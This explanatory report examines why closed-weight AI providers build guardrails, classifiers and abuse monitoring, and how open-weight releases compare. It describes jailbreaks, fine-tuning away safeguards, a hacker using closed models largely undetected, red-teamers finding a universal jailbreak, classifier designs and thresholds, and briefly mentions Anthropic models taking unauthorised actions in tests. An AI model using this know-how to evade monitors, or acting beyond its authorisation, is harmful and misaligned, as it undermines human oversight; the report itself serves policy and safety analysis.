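# Why closed-weight AI providers invest in guardrails and abuse monitoring, and whether open-weight releases can match them

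## What a provider controls when it keeps or publishes model weights

A large language model produces text and code by running a user's input through billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who has the file.

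OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. These closed-weight models run only on servers that the provider controls or authorises. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 have mostly come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai (which makes the GLM models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and DeepSeek. American firms have also published weights, including OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025 and Amazon with Ergo in December 2026.

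An open-weight release discloses less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. People who download such a model can change its behavior, but they usually cannot trace how training produced that behavior.

### Safeguards and the ways round them

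A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse of a model. Developers build some safeguards into the weights. They can filter the training data to remove material on weapons, for example, so that the model never learns it. They can also use refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

Other safeguards are outside the weights. A classifier is a separate system that scans requests or answers and flags or blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Trained refusals and classifiers are both guardrails, meaning safeguards that act on a request or answer as it happens. Abuse monitoring is a slower process in which the provider reviews use across many requests and accounts to find, ban and report people who misuse the model. A provider can also check who its customers are, and may give vetted ones a version with fewer guardrails, an arrangement called trusted access.

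Developers combine these measures because each one can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compiled developers' own figures on inputs written to circumvent a model's safeguards. The success rate of these attacks had been falling, but attackers who got ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

An attacker can get around a model's safeguards in two broad ways, jailbreaking and fine-tuning. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails without changing its weights, and it can work on both closed and open models. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Businesses use it to add skills, but it can also remove safeguards, and anyone who holds the weights can do as much of it as they can afford. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*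 that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is therefore tamper resistance, which means making safeguards expensive to remove.

### Three places a model can run

The safeguards a provider can enforce depend on whose machines run the model. With a closed-weight model, every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can read it, block it or trace it to an account, and can also change the model quickly. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot roll back downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

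Companies called hosts can also run an open-weight model on their servers and sell access to it. This is a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. A host sees its customers' requests just as a closed provider does. The host decides whether to screen them, and the company that trained the model may have no say.

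The remaining setting is the user's own hardware, where nobody else sees what the user does with the model. That privacy is much of the attraction, but it also covers users with bad intentions. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) points out that a firm running its own copy can guarantee that sensitive data never leaves its premises. No supplier can alter or retire that copy, either.

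In the table below, "enforceable" means the provider can impose the measure on every user, "optional" means whoever runs the model can keep or drop it, and "absent" means nobody can apply it.

| Safeguard | Closed-weight model on its provider's servers | Open-weight model on a host's servers | Open-weight model on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Enforceable | Optional: the host can serve the filtered original or a retrained copy | Optional: the user can try to train the missing knowledge back in, which takes more work than removing refusals |
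| Refusal training | Enforceable, though some jailbreaks get past it | Optional: the host picks the version it serves | Optional: the user can remove it cheaply |
| Classifiers | Enforceable | Optional: the host decides whether to run them | Optional: the user can leave them off |
| Account monitoring and bans | Enforceable | Optional for the host; the developer has no view of the accounts | Absent |
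| Identity checks | Enforceable | Optional for the host | Absent once copies circulate |
| Patching and withdrawal | Enforceable | Optional: the host can switch versions or stop serving the model | Patching is optional; withdrawal is absent |

Safeguards in the middle column are optional for the host, but once the host adopts one, customers who can only send requests cannot switch it off. Their position is close to that of a closed provider's customers, except that they can move to a laxer host or download the weights.

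Many open-weight developers, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, also sell access to their own models through hosted services, where they can run classifiers, monitor accounts and ban users. No technical barrier stops them from matching closed providers on those services, so whether they do depends on whether they have the money and the will. For copies that run elsewhere, the developer has only the safeguards it built into the weights and the decisions it made before publishing them. Z.ai acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

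In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro through a series of simulated cyberattacks, as reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It did not use either developer's own service, so their monitoring of customers, however careful, could not have detected the attacks. UK AISI also said that the safeguards built into the weights largely did not impede its tests.

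A provider can also have the power to enforce a guardrail without using it. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or from carrying out offensive operations in a simulated network. The assessment came out on July 23, when Moonshot still had all the powers in the table's first column.

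A developer can't control copies of a model that others have downloaded, so it has to do most of the useful safety work before the download. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by UK AISI's safeguards researchers, identifies two techniques as especially important. The first is filtering the training data, and the second is a full-access audit, in which testers get the weights and measure the worst the model can do after deliberate tampering. A developer can also release in stages, starting with hosted access and monitoring how people use it, or decide not to publish the weights. Removing the download page later slows the spread of a model, but existing copies keep working.

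### Marginal risk

None of this settles whether a given release is dangerous. An open-weight model with no working safeguards may add very little harm if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

This example uses invented numbers throughout. Each year, 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of computer break-in, and 50 of them would succeed with the help of a newly published open-weight model. Only the alternatives to the release differ between rows.

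| What the attackers could use anyway (invented figures) | Successes without the release | Successes with it | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and older software | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| An equally capable closed model whose guardrails stop most misuse | 26 | 50 | 24 |
| The same closed model, with guardrails that often fail | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| An equally capable open-weight model, already public | 49 | 50 | 1 |

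The two middle rows imply that the better a closed provider's guardrails work, the more harm a comparable open release adds, because the guardrails have reduced the harm that would occur without it. An open-weight developer who argues that "the closed models can already do this" is therefore relying on those guardrails being weak or not covering the misuse in question.

The extra risk from a release also depends on how soon a rival would publish an equally capable model. If a rival will do so in four months regardless, the second row's 24 extra break-ins a year shrink to 8, since the release only brings them forward. This is a fair argument for any single developer, but it is less reassuring when every developer uses it. Six releases that each add 5 successes raise the total from 20 to 50, even though no single release has a large marginal risk. Much of the disagreement over open releases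 is about which baseline to use, which the formula does not specify.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The baseline depends heavily on the performance gap between closed and open-weight models. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now.

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed-weight models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The range reflects two types of test. On 70 short tasks, each exercising a particular skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On long simulated attacks against whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5,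 which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gave the second comparison less weight because it had fewer such networks to test on. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, but found its overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Kimi K3 did not repeat it. On a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but far short of the best American models' 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on the cyber index of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put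 the lag at six to seven months. Epoch's index and UK AISI's tests measure the lag differently, so this higher figure does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened since July.

For general ability, the lag looks shorter. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, based on a composite index of test scores. By December 3, 2026, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows every day until the next strong open release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures do not show the lag shrinking steadily, since Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024.

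The short estimates deserve some suspicion. CAISI's April 2026 evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while UK AISI found a gap of five months on its short cyber tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may also overstate the gap, since testers often use outside hosts, some of which may serve a degraded version of the model. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. Most of the 2026 estimates fall between three and eight months, and a more exact figure depends on the test.

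These comparisons measure what the models can do, but safeguards also affect how useful a model is to an attacker. For the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers had the system-level safeguards on the American closed models disabled to measure their full capability, but the public versions have them switched on. An attacker therefore has to choose between a stronger model with guardrails and account monitoring and a weaker one with neither. The weaker one is also often far cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For some kinds of misuse, an open-weight model could become the better tool months before it matches closed models on any benchmark.

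## Anthropic's 2025 decision to add heavy safeguards, and the reasons closed providers give

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the heaviest safeguards it had yet used, before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules it wrote for itself. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For Opus 4 it used ASL-3, which it designed to withstand sophisticated attackers short of a national government. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, stayed at ASL-2, according to the models' system card (the technical report that accompanies a release).

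Under the policy, a model needs the higher level if it reaches a capability threshold or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is far enough below one. Opus 4 fell under the second condition, because Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it did not know whether the model's abilities required ASL-3. According to a critical forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, TIME reported that safety evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

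Anthropic had anticipated this when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it judged not to need ASL-3. It wanted to build and test the protections before it depended on them. It could also loosen them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A developer that publishes weights with too few safeguards can't correct the mistake by adding more later.

The new protections were narrowly aimed at stopping the model from guiding someone through a long series of steps towards a CBRN weapon, where that guidance added to what the person could do without a language model. This test of marginal risk uses a world without chatbots as its baseline. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get past the guardrails consistently enough to extract a whole chain of instructions. It did not try to block single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical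 formula for sarin. The ASL-3 guardrails also did not cover cyberattacks, fraud or anything else unrelated to CBRN weapons.

Within that target, Anthropic added real-time classifiers, paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and ran slower checks on past use. It planned to respond to new jailbreaks by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them. It described the extra computation as moderate and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions.

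ASL-3 also covers theft of the model's weights. Anyone who stole them could run Opus 4 without the classifiers, which would make it an uncontrolled open model. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The file is so large that a thief would have to either send a conspicuous burst of traffic or spend a long time copying it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both halves of the standard in more detail.

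### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI made a similar choice a month later. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training who want to create a biological or chemical threat. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing such a model until the company is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach the High level, and rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on models below the threshold, including o3.

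Both companies therefore acted on a forecast, but OpenAI's restrictions were broader. It trained its models to give the general public only high-level answers on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, without step-by-step instructions or laboratory troubleshooting. This makes it harder for a novice to piece together a dangerous procedure from harmless-looking questions. It also gives many honest biologists worse answers, and OpenAI said it was developing a way to give vetted institutions fuller access.

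These statements are mostly about preventing catastrophe. Closed providers and their supporters also cite responsibility, the law, reputation, copying and the needs of defenders, and some of these reasons are much better supported than others.

### A few uses could be catastrophic

Safeguards can be worth their cost even if only a tiny share of uses could do enormous damage. To use invented numbers, if an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage and safeguards cut its yearly probability from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, they are worth $100 million a year. Safeguards against such damage also need to be unusually reliable. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI representative said the company needed near perfection, with human reviewers quickly catching whatever automated detection missed.

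But nobody knows the probabilities. If the same safeguards reduce the risk by one in a million, they are worth only $1 million a year. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test, and that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier for would-be attackers. A premise this uncertain could justify almost any restriction. ASL-3's narrow target partly addresses this problem by limiting how much the provider restricts based on a guess.

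The evidence is stronger for hacking, because testers can have a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets, but they can't run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen. In both fields, the premise also applies to open-weight developers, because an attack does the same damage whether the attacker used the model through a provider's service or downloaded it.

### Whoever can see misuse is responsible for stopping it

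One argument for safeguards is that closed providers have a duty to prevent harm because they have an unusually good view of how people use their products and the power to intervene. For example, when OpenAI's biology monitors flag an answer as unsafe, they block it and trigger an automated review, with human reviewers joining when needed. OpenAI can then suspend the account and, in the worst cases, notify the police.

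More than one company can be responsible for a model's safety. Security researcher Alex Stamos explained in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on why the US should lift its Fable and Mythos export ban* that Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models for its own cloud customers, has to do some of the safety work itself. By the same reasoning, a host that sells access to an open-weight model is partly responsible for what its customers do with it.

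But a provider can read a request without recognising it as misuse. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, described a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS obtained the hacker's files and found that he was not especially skilled. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren's explanation is that legitimate security testing and criminal hacking can look the same unless the provider knows who the user is and what they intend. This is a reason for providers to check identities and monitor accounts over time rather than rely on guardrails alone.

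If responsibility depends on being able to see and stop misuse, a developer could escape responsibility by publishing the weights and giving up that ability. A more sensible rule would hold the developer responsible for the decision to publish, which it controls completely.

### Regulators and courts may punish a provider that does too little

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them, which includes assessing severe risks such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, adding safeguards, and reporting serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. A company that publishes a model's weights still has these duties if the model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk.

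The United States has no comparable federal law, but companies there still face legal pressure. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

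The government can also intervene much faster than a court. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was considering stricter oversight because of new models' cybersecurity capabilities. A month later, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take two models down after a reported guardrail failure, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the Commerce Department acted under export controls three days after the models' public release. After that, any closed provider knew that it could lose a product because of a failed guardrail.

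Legal pressure can't easily explain the ASL-3 decision, though, since Anthropic made it before the EU finished its code, and no US law required it. The pressure also falls mainly on companies that can shut off access to their models. Lawfare reported Anthropic's claim that the weakness behind the June shutdown was common among openly available models, but no order could have recalled the copies of those models already on people's computers. If regulators punish only failures in models that can be shut off, they give developers a reason to release weights openly.

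### Customers may leave

Providers also say that good safeguards attract customers and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the effect a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

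Grok shows what can happen when a closed provider neglects its guardrails. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI ran the model on its own servers and could have blocked these requests. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. The company first limited image generation on X to paying users. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

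Large investors and buyers were less troubled. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on January 6, while the images were spreading. Less than a week later, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. This is evidence against the theory that the market punishes weak guardrails, at least when the victims are not the customers. Governments applied most of the visible pressure. But once xAI decided to act, it could change the product for everyone.

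### Rivals can copy a model through its answers

A competitor can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that distillation was a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a model trained this way could gain Claude's skills without its safeguards.

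Preventing distillation is a good reason to verify customers and look for suspicious patterns across accounts. It is a much weaker reason for guardrails against dangerous content, because a rival who wants a better programming model can ask ordinary programming questions. It also mainly benefits the provider. Distillation is widespread, and a laboratory that uses it to make cheap models may do the public more good than harm. This reason hardly applies to open-weight developers, who have already given the whole model away.

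### Defenders need a head start

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. In a few weeks it had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, which suggests that other developers would reach them just by building better programming models.

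Project Glasswing gave defenders access to Mythos first. Anthropic's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI ran a parallel programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Just Security described both programmes as attempts to let defenders find and fix flaws before malicious hackers got similar tools. It also reported that at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

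Early results were impressive where an organisation could fix its own code. A May 2026 update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress was far slower in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious across more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance reported 97 patches for 1,596 disclosed flaws, including less serious ones. Some maintainers asked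 Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

A head start does little for defenders if attackers get similar capabilities before the flaws are patched. Anthropic expected other companies to build models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, according to SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, according to R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August, according to Axios, and Z.ai published its weights two weeks later, less than five months after the Glasswing announcement.

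R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the barrier failed even sooner, because two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results from older open-weight models within weeks. These comparisons probably overstate how fast open models caught up. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, but it still trailed the best closed models on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated network attacks, a harder task than finding individual bugs.

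Even so, if open-source maintainers had continued at the rate of the first 45 days, they would have patched only about 240 serious flaws by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, roughly 6% of the estimated total. The real number was probably higher, since Anthropic expected many more patches as the customary 90-day disclosure period went on. Each patch also has to reach the people who use the software.

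A head start still helps defenders after other models catch up. A flaw that everyone has patched by June is useless to an attacker in September, whatever model the attacker has. The head start therefore helped large companies that could fix and update their own products quickly the most, and small projects and the people who depend on them the least. Uren argued that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors was an unwinnable battle and that governments should concentrate on tightening security. That argument is a reason not to rely on a permanent barrier, but it supports using a temporary one to fix as much as possible.

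The same strategy is harder to apply in biology. A software company can sometimes ship a patch in days, but a new vaccine or a national screening system takes much longer, so a lead of a few months helps defenders less. OpenAI has tried the strategy by offering sponsored access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to trusted developers working on disease detection, screening and medical countermeasures, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

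### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards require computing power to run classifiers, and they can also delay releases. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei said Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were not yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Amodei as calling such delays "costly". Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

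The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and no particular incident prompted it, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

By the start of September, after its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic had also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had paused development of new features (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By late November, it was moving more than 100 further employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Much of this effort went into controlling the models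 themselves, so not all of it counts as investment in preventing misuse by customers.

Safeguards also burden users. Guardrails meant for criminals hindered security professionals, so Anthropic set up a programme to give verified professionals fewer restrictions. By October 2026 the programme had three tiers of access, each with its own application.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that this caution is good for business. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its claims. UK AISI's tests are evidence against his view of Mythos, at least for complete attacks. His complaint about secrecy is fair, but publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers,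 and Anthropic said it would give more detail once users had the fixes.

Critics can also point to the commercial timing. On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, and on June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails, according to The Next Web. Anthropic either made very fast progress in those 18 days or lowered its standard. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose by about 7% when it announced the training delay, 11 days after they began trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, but it does show that the delay did not scare investors away.

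Restricted access can also strengthen the companies that control it. After the initial credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that a panicked response to Mythos could concentrate power over AI. Suspicion of self-interest is strongest when a closed provider argues for restrictions on open weights, since those restrictions would hamper its competitors.

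Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that its example pushes other companies to improve. Outsiders can't easily check the first claim, because they don't know what Anthropic would have earned otherwise. But some safeguards visibly cost money with no obvious return, and the ASL-3 decision is the best example. Anthropic accepted that it would spend more on computing and wrongly block some customers to guard against a danger it had not confirmed. It may still have expected to benefit later, from a better reputation or from avoiding a disaster that would have ruined the company.

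## Claude Fable 5: how real-time guardrails work and what followed a reported failure

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, two months after it had held back Mythos Preview, a model with similar hacking skills. It relied on new guardrails to prevent misuse of those skills. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the guardrails, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, a report that someone had got past the guardrails led the US government to force the model offline.

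### What happens to a request

When a user sends Fable 5 a request, classifiers check it for signs of three things: dangerous cybersecurity work, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. If no classifier is triggered, Fable 5 answers, and the classifiers check the answer as well. If one is triggered, the system hands the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5 and tells the user. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

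The hand-over makes false alarms less disruptive. A programmer whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. Anthropic can also set the system to block flagged requests outright, as it did when it tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks. The model made no progress on the tasks, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in that test.

Anthropic described Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones, whose design it has published. The earlier classifiers began with a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude used the rules to write thousands of sample requests and answers, some of which were translated or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trained the classifiers on these samples.

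Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a newer version, which Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It checks each exchange in two stages:

1. A probe scores every exchange. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. It keeps a running average, so one odd word is not enough to trigger it.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a small language model trained for the purpose reads the request and the answer together. This helps because either one can look harmless by itself.

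The system then combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system stops the answer. The first stage can be oversensitive because it only sends an exchange for a second look. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system refused 0.05%. The probe also requires very little computation, about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token in the paper's example, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

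None of this requires secret weights, so a host could train a probe for an open-weight model and run it on every customer's requests.

Anthropic also checks conversations after Claude responds. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. Since June it has also asked Claude to assess each conversation immediately after responding. The assessment notes any potentially harmful request, the type of harm and how urgently a human should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported that this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another classifier, these figures do not measure misuse that both systems missed.

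### Four categories of cyber request

After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers are trained to distinguish. Two of them cover dual-use work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
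| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a system's security), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
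| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

Some prohibited techniques have legitimate uses, but Anthropic judged that they help attackers far more than defenders. These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking.

The line between the two middle categories depends partly on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that only top experts could otherwise find. If many available models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and fix it. A request in the second category today could therefore move to the third after a strong open-weight release.

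Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through. The margin catches dangerous requests that look slightly safer than they are, and it also makes small jailbreaks less useful. An attacker who gets just past the boundary will usually reach only something in the margin, such as routine defensive work, which is far from a working cyberattack.

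Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users. It was even more cautious in biology and chemistry, where it sent most requests to Opus 4.8. It could relax these settings later without retraining Fable 5 itself. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

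### Why the same model was also sold as Mythos 5

A classifier can't reliably tell a penetration tester from a criminal from their requests, so Anthropic vetted customers instead. On the day it launched Fable 5, it also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber guardrails, to the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

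Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for biologists, who would get Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry guardrails removed but the cyber guardrails still on. Vetted virologists have no particular need to write exploits. In September, Anthropic kept the same basic split, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

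### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic has tested its classifiers most thoroughly on CBRN weapons, using automated tests and red-teaming. The automated tests measure how many known attacks succeed. In red-teaming, people try to break the system, often for a cash prize, and mainly look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a whole set of forbidden questions.

| | 2025 version | 2026 successor |
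|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Cut the success rate of 10,000 automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 human attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38% more of users' harmless requests | 0.05% of real traffic |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The 2025 version blocked about 95% of the attacks that would have got past Claude's own training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reported two red-teaming exercises. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then put an improved version online for a week. It held out for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

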